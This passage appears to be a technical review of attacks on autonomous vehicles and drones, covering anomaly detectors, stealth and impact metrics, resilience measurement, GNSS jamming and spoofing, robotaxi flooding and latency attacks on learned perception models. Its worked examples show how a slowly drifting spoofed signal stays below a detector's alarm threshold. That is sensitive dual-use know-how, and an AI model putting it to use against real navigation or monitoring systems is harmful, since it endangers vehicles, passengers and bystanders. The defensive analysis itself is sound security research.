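The *chi-squared detector* squares the residual and divides the result by the residual's normal variance. If the drone's filter predicts a height of 60 metres with a variance of 4, and its lidar has a variance of 1, the residual has a variance of 5. A reading of 63 metres gives 3²/5 = 1.8, which is within the normal range. If the predicted height is 66 metres and a faulty lidar reads zero, the result is 66²/5, or about 871. With several sensors, the formula becomes rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ contains their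 variances and covariances.

A threshold of 9 corresponds to a residual of three standard deviations, or 6.7 metres for this drone. If the noise is normally distributed, noise alone will exceed the threshold about once in 370 checks, or about every 37 seconds at ten checks a second. Raising the threshold to 25 reduces false alarms to about one every two days of flight, but a reading can then be 11 metres off without triggering the alarm.

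The chi-squared detector judges each residual separately, so it is poor at catching a small error that persists. A *cumulative-sum detector*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S[k+1] = max(0, S[k] + r[k] − b).

Subtracting the allowance b from the total at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second total tracks negative errors in the same way. Suppose r is in standard deviations, b is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. A steady residual of 1 adds 0.5 at each step and triggers the alarm after ten steps, while its chi-squared value stays at 1, far below the threshold of 9. A steady residual of 0.4 never accumulates because it is smaller than b, and neither detector flags it.

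Whether an attack is stealthy depends on the detector as well as the attack. A chi-squared test may miss an attack that a CUSUM test easily detects, and a satellite navigation signal that drifts slowly can stay below a detection threshold that a sudden jump would exceed. The same calculations determine whether a detector catches the error from a sensor that is wearing out, even though nobody is trying to hide it.

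### The largest undetected loss

If some attacks will always stay below the threshold, a designer needs to know how much damage they can do. Anand and colleagues define an *impact metric* for this purpose:

I = the largest J that any attack can cause, provided that f(r) ≤ τ.

J is the performance loss, for example the total distance between a drone's actual and intended paths. The detector outputs f(r). The equations of the machine, its controller and its detector determine how each possible attack changes J and r. The calculation searches over every attack the model allows. A high I means that the system is fragile.

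Designers can use the metric to calculate how much more undetected error an attack can cause when they make an alarm less sensitive. In a linear model, doubling an attack doubles both the residual and the resulting error. If the drone's designers raise the chi-squared threshold from 9 to 25 to avoid false alarms, the permitted residual and the worst undetected error both grow by two-thirds, ignoring noise.

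Anand and colleagues illustrate stealth with a simulation of seven connected water tanks. The operator wants a constant level in tank 6 but measures only tank 1. A controller keeps tank 1 steady by adjusting the supply to tanks 1 and 2, and the designers rely on this to keep tank 6 steady too. The detector adds up the squared deviations in tank 1 and raises an alarm if the square root of the total exceeds 1. An attacker adds a small, fluctuating false signal to the supply command. The detector's output stays below 1, so it raises no alarm, but the error in tank 6 becomes large.

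This happens because, in the model, only a tenth of the disturbance goes to tank 1. The rest goes to tank 2, which has no sensor and sends most of its outflow to tank 6. Tank 6 keeps 99.9 per cent of its contents from one step to the next, so errors there build up. If it receives 0.05 units too little at every step, it is almost 5 units short after 100 steps and about 32 units short after 1,000, and the shortfall levels off only at 50. A tank that kept 20 per cent of its contents would never be more than about 0.06 units short. The alarm works as designed, but it is attached to a tank that the attack barely disturbs. A gauge in tank 6 would reveal the error.

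These figures also show how much the result depends on the period over which the loss is added up, and Anand and colleagues note that there are no general guidelines for choosing it. The result also depends on the choice of J. Some researchers measure the volume of all the states that an attacker could push the machine into, while others measure the distance from those states to the limits of safe operation, or the probability of crossing them. Measures based on safety limits are closer to what an operator cares about, because a large error in an empty field may be harmless while a small one next to a crane is not. These measures often rely on approximate shapes that are bigger than the true set of reachable states, which makes a system look worse than it is.

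### Unbounded impact

For some systems, I is infinite, which means that in the model an attacker can cause any amount of damage without triggering an alarm. The pair of water tanks with a single shared gauge has this weakness because pumping water between them never changes the reading.

An infinite value means that the detector places no limit on the damage, and only the machine's physical limits do. A water tank reaches its limit when it overflows or its pump hits top speed, which may be tolerable, but an aircraft usually reaches its limit by crashing.

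Anand and colleagues point out that if a machine is unstable by nature, like a drone that would tip over without constant correction, an attacker may be able to make the error in its state estimate grow forever with a signal of finite energy. Infinite values also make the metric useless for comparing designs, because a designer can't rank two controllers that both score infinity. To avoid this, some researchers count only attacks after which the machine returns to its normal state. Others limit the attack's total energy, which gives a finite value for any system that is stable under its controller. The analyst then has to justify the limit, since real attackers aren't bound by it.

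### What the attacker knows

Researchers normally calculate the impact metric by assuming that the attacker knows the whole model: the machine, the controller, the detector and the exact threshold. Anand and colleagues defend this as a useful worst case, but they also say that it is far from reality for both sides to know everything. The assumption is worth testing because it can completely change the calculated impact.

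In a *covert* attack, the attacker alters the commands and subtracts the effects from the sensor readings. If the attacker has a perfect model of the system and access to every channel, the subtraction is exact. The attack is then provably undetectable and its impact is unbounded, so the metric has the same value for every system. If the model is imperfect, the subtraction leaves a remainder in the readings that the detector can use. Operators can deliberately make the attacker's model less accurate. In multiplicative watermarking, the machine passes its readings through a secret filter before sending them, and the controller reverses the filter on arrival. An attacker who doesn't know the filter subtracts the wrong signal.

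Analysts can include the attacker's uncertainty about the machine in the calculation. Suppose the attacker knows only that the machine is one of ten equally likely versions. A certain attack causes a loss of 100 on one version without setting off an alarm, but sets off the alarm on the other nine. Anand and colleagues' formula counts the loss as zero whenever there is an alarm, so the expected loss is 10 and the worst case is 100. An insurer might use the expected loss and an aviation regulator the worst case. Both figures assume that detecting an attack prevents the loss. That is reasonable for a reservoir that takes hours to drain, but an alarm is little help to a drone whose motors have stopped at 66 metres unless the software acts on it at once.

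An attack designed for a standard version of a machine will stand out if the operator has an accurate model of the actual machine. If the operator's model is also rough, the residual is hard to distinguish from the model's own error, and the operator may well dismiss it. The worst-case value is most useful for comparing two designs under identical assumptions, and is a poor forecast of what a particular attacker will do.

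### The resilience curve

The impact metric covers attacks that stay hidden. Many threat vectors are obvious within seconds, and what matters then is how far performance falls and how quickly it returns. Engineers plot performance over time, and the result is called a resilience curve. *Resilience* is the ability to resist and recover from harm, or adapt to it. Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, start from the area under this curve:

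R = (area under F(t) during the mission) / (F(0) × T).

F(t) is the system's functionality at time t, F(0) is its normal level before the attack, and T is the length of the mission. A mission without disruption scores 1.

In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed boat maps the seabed for 120 minutes. During the mission, its mapping rate falls to 40 per cent of normal for 30 minutes, then recovers in a straight line over the next 20. The boat loses 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes of work during the low period and half of 0.6 × 20, or 6 minutes, during the recovery. The total loss is 24 minutes, or 20 per cent of the mission, so R is 0.8. The boat would have lost the same amount of work if it had stopped completely for 24 minutes and then resumed at full speed.

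The two events could have very different consequences. Suppose the mapping rate is proportional to the boat's speed, and the boat needs a quarter of its normal speed to steer against the current.

| | Slowdown | Total stop |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| R | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest rate | 40% | 0% |
| Time too slow to steer | None | 24 minutes |
| Time until back to normal | 50 minutes | 24 minutes |

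The boat that slows down stays in control throughout, while the one that stops may drift onto rocks, even though it recovers sooner. An operator therefore needs at least the lowest point and the time below the safety floor, as well as the area. Anand and colleagues list other useful measures. Some come from the shape of the curve, such as the largest deviation, the time to reach it and the time to settle. Others are time limits, such as how long a system can be under attack before it violates a safety constraint.

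R has further weaknesses. If the boat's mission lasts 240 minutes, the same 24-minute loss gives an R of 0.9, although the boat is no tougher. A boat that survives a mild attack will also score higher than an identical boat that survives a severe one. Ligo and colleagues call this confounding resilience with the effectiveness of the attack, and suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time. That would make comparisons fairer, but it requires a unit of effort, which they do not supply. They also point out that a mission may need one function in its first half and another in its second, so the harm from losing a function depends on when it is lost.

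Evaluating a mission with several goals requires a way to combine their scores. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared scores. If two goals have equal weight and both score 0.7, the result is 0.7. If one scores 1 and the other 0, the result is 0.71. A boat that covers its whole route but records no data would score slightly higher than one that does 70 per cent of both jobs. Squaring favours uneven results, which is a flaw wherever one failed goal can ruin a mission.

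### Measuring resilience by experiment

Kott and Linkov, who work at US Army research organisations, want engineers to test resilience the way they test metal. To measure fatigue, a laboratory bends a sample repeatedly under a known load and counts the cycles until it breaks. To measure an autonomous system's resilience, engineers would define a representative mission, apply a cyberattack of controlled strength, and record how much of the mission the system completes. Kott and Linkov consider checklists and simulations useful, but do not count them as measurements, nor do they count exercises in which hired specialists attack a system. Ligo and colleagues add that such exercises usually happen only once, so their results can't be analysed statistically.

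Defences can backfire, which is one reason to measure their effect. Each added mechanism may give attackers another point of entry or interfere with existing mechanisms, and an automatic response may disable software that the machine needs. Kott and Linkov conclude that the only way to know whether a defence helps is to measure resilience with and without it. They also propose four checks on the measurement. R should be roughly the same across repeated tests and across similar missions, and it should rise with stronger defences and fall with stronger attacks. If a result fails one of these checks without a plausible explanation, the method is suspect.

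Ellis and colleagues, including Kott, built an inexpensive test bed for such experiments. It connects electronic control units from a Toyota security test kit to a six-wheeled military vehicle simulated in a video game engine. In their case study, malware keeps the engine's cooling fan from switching off. The fan draws about 50 horsepower, which reduces the torque available at the wheels by roughly a quarter. The defence software monitors the coolant temperature, waits to confirm that the anomaly persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds.

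The attack began at 283 seconds in one run and 619 seconds in the other. Over the affected period, the area under the fuel-efficiency curve was 10.76 per cent smaller in the first run and 11.42 per cent smaller in the second than in a run with no attack. These percentages exclude the unaffected part of the 800-second run, so they are not comparable with the boat's 20 per cent, which is a share of the whole mission.

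The team also fitted an equation to the curves:

dF/dt = (F_N − F)B − FM.

F_N is normal functionality, M is the strength of the malware and B is the strength of everything that helps the vehicle recover. M acts first, and B takes over when recovery begins. The fitted M was 0.008 per second in both runs, and B was 0.048 in one and 0.046 in the other. At these values, the malware alone would halve functionality in about 87 seconds, while recovery halves the remaining shortfall about every 15 seconds. The fitted recovery began roughly 100 seconds after the malware took effect. A defence that reacted sooner would save more fuel but would also raise false alarms, reinstalling software in response to harmless fluctuations. An engineer can tell from the separate values, but not from the area, whether to work on resisting the attack, noticing it or recovering from it.

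The two runs agreed closely, which is encouraging for repeatability, but two runs are too few to show how much R normally varies. Both used the same attack and the same defence, so they don't test whether R rises with better defences or falls with stronger attacks. The experiment also doesn't meet Kott and Linkov's own definition of a measurement, because the vehicle, the fan controller and the malware's effects were all simulated. Ellis and colleagues planned to repeat it on an actual vehicle.

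Fuel efficiency fluctuates widely from second to second, so the researchers averaged it over a moving window of 72 seconds. This suits a stuck fan, which wastes fuel slowly, but it could hide a brief, dangerous failure. If steering were measured the same way, a complete loss of control for five seconds would look like a dip of about 7 per cent. Fuel efficiency also measures the vehicle's performance, not the success of its mission. Burning more fuel does not affect the mission if the vehicle still arrives on time with some to spare, but the mission fails if the vehicle runs out just before its destination.

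Later work has moved towards more trials and more specific definitions. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a method and test bed for running repeatable experiments on a truck with an autonomous cyber-defence system and collecting data as the truck travels its route. For computer networks, *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) replaces average functionality with a definition of resilience that prioritises the defender's objectives and tracks the attack as it develops. A hospital could then give its patient monitors more weight than its visitors' Wi-Fi, whereas an average over all machines would weight them equally.

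## Blocked signals and exhausted resources

Many threat vectors take away something an autonomous system needs, such as a radio signal, computing time, battery charge or a road that its planner accepts as clear. In security terms, this is a loss of availability. The readings that still arrive may all be correct. The harm depends largely on how long the system can manage without the missing resource.

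### Jamming of satellite navigation

Jamming drowns a wanted radio signal in interference. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. A radio signal spreads over a growing area as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance:

S = P / (4πd²).

P is the transmitter's power, d is the distance, and S is the power that reaches each square metre. A transmitter 20 km from a receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger. Satellites aim their signals at the Earth, and receivers can pick a known signal out of somewhat stronger noise, but this doesn't make up for the difference in distance. The same law limits the jammer, which needs four times the power to double its range. Hills and the curve of the Earth also block its signal, so an aircraft at cruising height is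 exposed to far more jammers than a car.

The jamming that affects airliners is mostly aimed at something else. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the association of air traffic control providers, names military transmitters and "personal privacy devices" as the main sources of jamming. These devices are cheap and illegal to operate in many countries.

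The most useful count of lost signals is in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade body. Between August 2021 and December 2025, aircraft in IATA's data-sharing programme lost GPS about 1.5 million times over roughly 30.7 million flights. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then rose slightly to 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as airlines submit late data. The numbers come from aircraft recordings, so they don't depend on pilots filing reports. They count losses rather than affected flights, and one flight can have several. The cause of a loss could be a jammer, a false signal or a solar storm, and the recordings don't show which.

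The effects of interference can continue after it stops. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover "in a significant number of cases", though it gave no percentage. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 400 km in 30 minutes.

Several other functions can fail along with the position. IATA links each of them to a type of accident:

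| Function | What the crew may lose | Accident it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Accurate position and satellite-guided approaches | Flying into terrain |
| Terrain warning | Warnings of high ground, or trust in them after false "pull up" calls | Flying into terrain |
| Position broadcasts | Reports that show other aircraft and controllers where it is | Mid-air collision |
| Collision avoidance | Warnings about nearby aircraft | Mid-air collision |
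| Data link and satellite communication | Text messages to and from controllers | Mid-air collision |
| Runway overrun protection | Warnings that the aircraft may not stop in time | Running off the runway |

The functions an aircraft loses when GPS is blocked depend on its receiver and on how the manufacturer connected it to other equipment. Text messaging with controllers can fail because each message needs a time stamp from the aircraft's clock, which GPS keeps correct. CANSO explains that controllers must then leave more space around the aircraft, which can keep nearby flights from using their most efficient altitudes. This makes the whole operation less efficient, even if every aircraft stays on course.

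All these figures come from crewed aircraft. Pilots who lose GPS can switch to ground beacons or inertial navigation, or ask a controller for directions. CANSO considers aviation systems generally resilient enough to overcome jamming. A small drone may have no receiver for ground beacons and no other way to check its position, but it flies low, where terrain may shield it from jamming. IATA's loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how often drones would fail in the same region.

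### Loss of the control link

A jammer can also block the radio link between a drone and its operator. Its success depends on how strong the two signals are when they reach the drone. If the operator is 8 km away, the jammer is 2 km away and both transmit at the same power, the jamming arrives (8/2)² = 16 times stronger than the operator's signal. According to Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, typical signs of jamming are a sudden increase in lost data packets and abnormal changes in signal strength. They add that on mobile phone networks, jamming the link from the drone to the masts is particularly effective at height, because the line of sight extends to several cells.

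An autonomous drone that already has its route may be able to finish the job without a link. If its stored instruction is to return to base instead, it needs to know its position, so the return may fail if the drone also loses satellite navigation.

Much of the recent evidence on drones comes from the war in Ukraine, where pilots steer most small attack drones by watching a video feed, so these drones depend more on their links than an autonomous delivery drone would. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian drones whose control links hop between frequencies, and concludes that Russian interference with those links has not disabled the small-drone fleet. Video links are still vulnerable on both sides. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a newsletter article, reports that only around 30 per cent of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences and attributes the low share to jamming.

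The two accounts are compatible, because cheap drones can be useful even if most of them fail. A radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent. At that price, if 30 per cent arrive, each arrival costs about $1,170.

Both armies have also turned to drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Fibre-optic models now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). The National Guard is not typical of Ukraine's forces, which the Kyiv Independent describes as far less reliant on cable than Russia's. On 19 November, a Ukrainian presidential adviser said Russia had stepped up its use of fibre-controlled Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya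 drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

A fibre-optic drone depends on a cable instead of a radio signal. The cable restricts the drone's range and movement, and both countries import most of it from China. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500. At the old price, a $350 drone with a spool cost $650, which is less than the $1,170 spent on radio drones for each one that arrives, even if some of the fibre drones fail. At the new price, the drone and spool cost $2,850, so radio drones are cheaper, even with the losses to jamming.

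The other way to avoid jamming is to navigate without a radio link. In visual navigation, a drone compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground, or follows features from one image to the next. This method needs no radio signal, but it works badly over open water or in fog. The Reset reports that Ukraine has fitted drones with thermal sensors that take over the steering on the final approach. It also reports that half of the drones Ukraine procured in 2025 were intended to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than one per cent. That figure reflects buyers' plans and doesn't show how many drones found their targets without a pilot.

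A supplier or government can also cut a link without interfering with the signal, for example by closing an account, which frequency hopping cannot prevent. Restrictions on US satellite services in October 2026 exposed Ukraine's reliance on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

### Flooding with ordinary requests

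Flooding exhausts a resource through volume. In July 2025, 50 people in San Francisco ordered driverless Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street at once and then didn't get in. Fortune (2026) reported that the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides there until the next morning. SFist (2025) reported that each person paid a $5 no-show charge, so the prank cost $250 in total. Each order was valid on its own, so a filter for malformed or unauthorised requests would have accepted them all.

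Floods can also target a vehicle's controller. Some controllers save computing time and bandwidth by recalculating only when an update arrives. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe attacks that send a stream of spurious updates to such controllers in groups of cooperating vehicles. These updates eliminate the savings and compete with useful messages.

Operators usually defend against floods by limiting how many requests they accept from each sender. This works less well when the requests come from 50 customers, and it doesn't work at all when a single normal-looking input is enough to overload the system.

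### Inputs that slow a learned model

Some learned models take longer to process some inputs than others, and an attacker can look for the slow inputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit this. An object detector, for example, first proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares them to remove duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair, so 100 boxes need about 5,000 comparisons and 19,000 boxes need about 180 million. An attacker alters the image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes where there are no objects.

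The total delay usually grows much less than the number of boxes. One attack, Groundswell, increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but the processing time only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. The detector also missed 82 per cent of the objects it had previously found, which would make the attack easier to notice. Under a milder version, the detector still found 64 per cent of those objects and processing took 24 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's developers had set for a highly automated car.

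Attacks on object tracking can cause longer delays because their effects build up. A tracker keeps a list of objects from one image to the next and compares every new detection with it, so false objects in one image create extra work in later ones. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average and slowed the whole camera system by a factor of 28. These figures would be consistent if tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the processing time. In a driving simulator, the attack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks.

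Attacks on the duplicate-removal step seem unlikely to work outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation of four such attacks on 15 detectors and seven kinds of hardware. The attacks did not transfer between detector versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a car used. The evaluators calculated that, on a graphics processor, the attacks could not generate enough boxes to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, they could delay one older detector by two seconds. The evaluation didn't cover attacks on tracking, for which the evidence of harm is stronger. However, those attacks were tested in simulators, on separate computers or on closed test vehicles, and none of the perception attacks that the survey compares had a full road trial.

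A designer can limit how long the comparison step takes by capping the number of boxes that enter it. A cap after that step limits only the number of results, because the computer has already done the work. Either cap can discard real objects on a crowded street.

Extra computation uses energy as well as time. Early experiments with such inputs, known as sponge examples, raised some language models' energy use about thirtyfold, while a later study of image classifiers measured an increase of at most about 3 per cent. The effect on a machine depends on how much of its energy goes into computing. If a drone uses 485 watts to fly and 15 watts to compute, doubling the computer's consumption shortens the flight by only about 3 per cent. The same doubling would cut battery life by about half in a sensor that spends nearly all its energy on computing. Batteries can also run out because a job takes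 longer than planned. Gazetteer SF reported that several Waymos lost power in traffic jams on a 4 July holiday and needed towing, without any attack.

### How a small slowdown becomes a long delay

The delay also depends on what happens to images that arrive while the computer is busy. Suppose a car's cameras supply 20 images a second and the computer takes 40 milliseconds on average to process each one. In the simplest queueing model, images arrive at random moments, processing times vary randomly and every image waits its turn. The mean delay between an image's arrival and its result is

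W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of images that arrive each second and μ is the number that the computer can process. At 40 milliseconds, μ is 25 and the delay is 1 / (25 − 20) = 0.2 seconds. If an attack raises the average processing time to 48 milliseconds, μ falls to 20.83 and the delay rises to 1.2 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 3 metres during the shorter delay and 18 metres during the longer one.

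Processing takes only 20 per cent longer, but the delay is six times as long because the computer has lost most of its spare capacity. At 50 milliseconds per image, it has no spare capacity left and the queue keeps growing. At 60 milliseconds, about 33 images are waiting after ten seconds, and clearing them would take another two seconds even if no more arrived.

Cameras normally take pictures at regular intervals, and accounting for this roughly halves both delays in this model. If the processing time were also constant, no queue would form until it exceeded 50 milliseconds. The model therefore exaggerates the delay for a single camera running at a steady rate, but it correctly shows that a small slowdown affects a system much more when it has little spare capacity.

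The computer can avoid a backlog by always processing the newest image and discarding the rest. That image is at most 50 milliseconds old when processing starts. After 48 milliseconds of processing, the result is on average less than 0.1 seconds old, and the car has travelled less than 1.5 metres since the image was taken. Discarding images doesn't make the computation faster, however. If an attack stretches processing to 500 milliseconds, the planner gets only two results a second, and the car travels 7.5 metres between them. Discarding images also doesn't clear false objects from a tracker's list.

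For these reasons, Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the share of missed deadlines, the longest run of misses, the backlog when the attack ends and the time the system needs to recover, as well as how many times slower the model becomes.

Queues of requests for human help grow in the same way. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars treat such junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some stationary cars also blocked others, so answering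 requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared the street.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

A car can stop without good reason even when it has all its signals and plenty of computing time. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for situations in which ordinary objects make a planner stop or abandon a manoeuvre. They considered only objects that should make no difference, such as cardboard boxes beside the road or a following car that stays in its lane, and not those for which stopping is correct, such as a box directly ahead.

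To automate the search, the researchers first had to define excessive caution, which they did with rules based on driving norms. For example, stationary objects entirely outside a lane should not stop a car from following that lane. Their software then rearranged simulated objects within those rules and kept the arrangements that brought the planner's code closer to a decision to stop. It found nine flaws in three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

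A flaw in Apollo came from a fixed safety margin. The planner kept 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object, even one outside the lane. With objects just beyond both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the space it counted as usable was

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The planner's default width for the car was 2.11 metres, so it classified an empty lane as blocked. A smaller margin would solve this but leave less room for errors in the car's estimate of its own position. Passing slowly with a smaller margin might be a better compromise, since a slow car can correct its course in a shorter distance.

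Wan and colleagues used simulation and recorded sensor data to demonstrate the flaws, so their results don't show how many commercial robotaxis have similar flaws. They cite a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and the company had to send a team. The cause is unknown, although the display inside the car showed that it had detected its surroundings correctly.

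### When a safe stop is the attacker's success

Stopping can be dangerous for a car in traffic, as it is for a drone in flight. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, but videos described in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

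Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for a minimum standard under which a car would not get credit for reaching a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. People outside the car may also be at risk. Fortune (2023) reported complaints that robotaxis in San Francisco had blocked fire engines and entered active fire scenes.

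An attacker who wants to interrupt a service or block a road succeeds when the cars stop, even if stopping was the right decision for each car. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might want to make a competitor look unreliable, or that someone might block the road outside a fire station. An operator therefore has to consider where the cars would stop, how long they would stay there and how cheaply someone could make them stop again. A ten-second stop for a doubtful object causes little disruption, whereas the Waymo prank halted a local service overnight for $250.

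Removing the stop would make a crash more likely, so operators try to make stops rarer, shorter and better placed. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for confirmation, but it also makes the cars' decisions depend more on the outage information being correct.

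## False signals to navigation and sensors

When a system loses a signal, it can usually detect the loss and switch to a fallback, such as pulling over or navigating by its accelerometers. A false signal does not trigger the fallback, so the system keeps operating, but with a wrong state estimate. Security specialists distinguish denial, which damages availability by taking a resource away, from deception, which damages integrity by supplying false information.

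Deception in satellite navigation is called spoofing. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) defines it as sending false signals that make a receiver calculate a wrong position, speed or time. The result looks valid, so the vehicle may never switch to another mode the way it would under jamming.

### How spoofing takes over a receiver

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance to a satellite by 300 metres. A spoofer transmits imitations of several satellites' signals with altered timing. If the receiver tracks the imitations, it calculates whatever position the spoofer has chosen. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that GPS is vulnerable to spoofing because its signals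 are weak and have a standardised, predictable structure.

The effect of a false signal depends on its strength. According to the survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a signal too weak to take over the receiver only adds noise, which makes the position less precise, much as jamming does. A very strong signal can take over immediately, but the calculated position may then jump, which a simple check would catch.

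A *carry-off* attack avoids the jump by starting with false signals that are synchronised with the real ones and slowly strengthening them until the receiver tracks them instead. The spoofer can then introduce an error gradually. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), which tested the method on a unit for connected cars, notes that the attack catalogue CAPEC rates it as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials it requires, but potentially very damaging. That rating does not cover cruder, undisguised spoofing, which affects aircraft every day.

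Digital signatures in the satellite messages would let a receiver reject forgeries, but the vast majority of receivers don't support them, according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025). An attacker can also record authentic signals and replay them with their signatures intact.

The standard early demonstration dates from 2012, when Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys sent a false signal from half a mile away to a drone owned by the University of Texas (*Drone Hack*). Its receiver calculated that the drone was rising, so the drone descended. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal proof that an attacker could commandeer a drone by spoofing. Iran had claimed to have captured a US surveillance drone this way in December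 2011. Some later papers repeat the claim as fact, but the university's statement treats it as unproven.

### How far a slow attack can push a vehicle

A simple model shows why a gradual error is effective. A vehicle is supposed to stay at position zero. At each step, its estimator moves the estimated position towards the satellite reading by a fraction L of the residual. This gain, set to 0.2 here, does the same job as the weight K in the Kalman filter. The vehicle then moves to bring its estimated position back to zero. The alarm goes off if the residual exceeds 3 metres.

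A spoofer adds a false offset that grows by s = 0.6 metres per step. The first reading is 0.6 metres, so the estimate moves by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 metres, and the vehicle moves 0.12 metres the other way to compensate. At the second step the offset is 1.2 metres and the vehicle is at −0.12, so the reading is 1.08 metres. Each correction removes a fifth of the residual r, and the spoofer adds another 0.6 metres:

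r[k+1] = (1 − L) × r[k] + s.

The residual stops growing when the two effects balance, at

r = s / L = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 metres.

The residual approaches 3 metres but never exceeds it, so the alarm stays silent. After 60 steps, the offset is 36 metres, of which the residual accounts for 3. The vehicle has moved the other 33 metres, but its estimated position is still within a metre of zero.

| False offset | Largest residual before or at the alarm | Alarm | Distance off course |
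|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.6 m per step | Just under 3 m | Never | 33 m after 60 steps |
| Grows by 1 m per step | 3.4 m | Fifth step | 1.6 m at the alarm |
| Jumps by 36 m | 36 m | First step | 0 m at the alarm |

The fastest drift that does not trigger the alarm equals the gain times the threshold. Reducing L to 0.05 would limit the drift to 0.15 metres per step, so the spoofer would need 240 steps to build up the same offset. However, the vehicle would also be slower to correct genuine errors, such as drift in its own accelerometers. Lowering the threshold would also limit the spoofed drift, but it would cause more false alarms.

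The model leaves out noise, which makes the attack look easier than it is. If the readings normally vary by a metre, noise will soon push a residual of almost 3 metres over the threshold. To leave a margin, a spoofer could add 0.3 metres per step, which keeps the residual below 1.5 metres but takes 120 steps to push the vehicle about 35 metres off course. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small errors, could still catch this. The spoofer also needs a rough idea of the gain and the threshold.

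The other omission is any independent check of position. A camera or lidar that compares the surroundings with a map could reveal an error of 33 metres, provided the map is accurate and the surroundings are distinctive. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that combining satellite positioning with such sensors reduces the impact of satellite spoofing. They add that the spoofer can often control the false position only to within metres. But the weight a vehicle gives each sensor varies from moment to moment. Shen and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, designed an attack that waits until the satellite position outweighs the more reliable sensors, then pushes the vehicle off the road.

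Drones that fly in a group can also compare the signals they receive, a defence that a single delivery drone doesn't have. Signals from a few nearby transmitters reach each drone from noticeably different angles, while signals from satellites 20,000 km away arrive almost in parallel. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) reports a 96 to 100 per cent probability of detecting a slow takeover within a minute. In the best case, when the swarm makes a turn and can measure the signals' frequencies precisely, the alarm comes after 1.5 seconds, when the drones are 1.5 metres off course. An attacker who knew the method and searched for better transmitter positions could weaken the evidence by at most 1.8 per cent against 16 drones, but by 8 to 42 per cent against four.

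### Spoofed aircraft and ships

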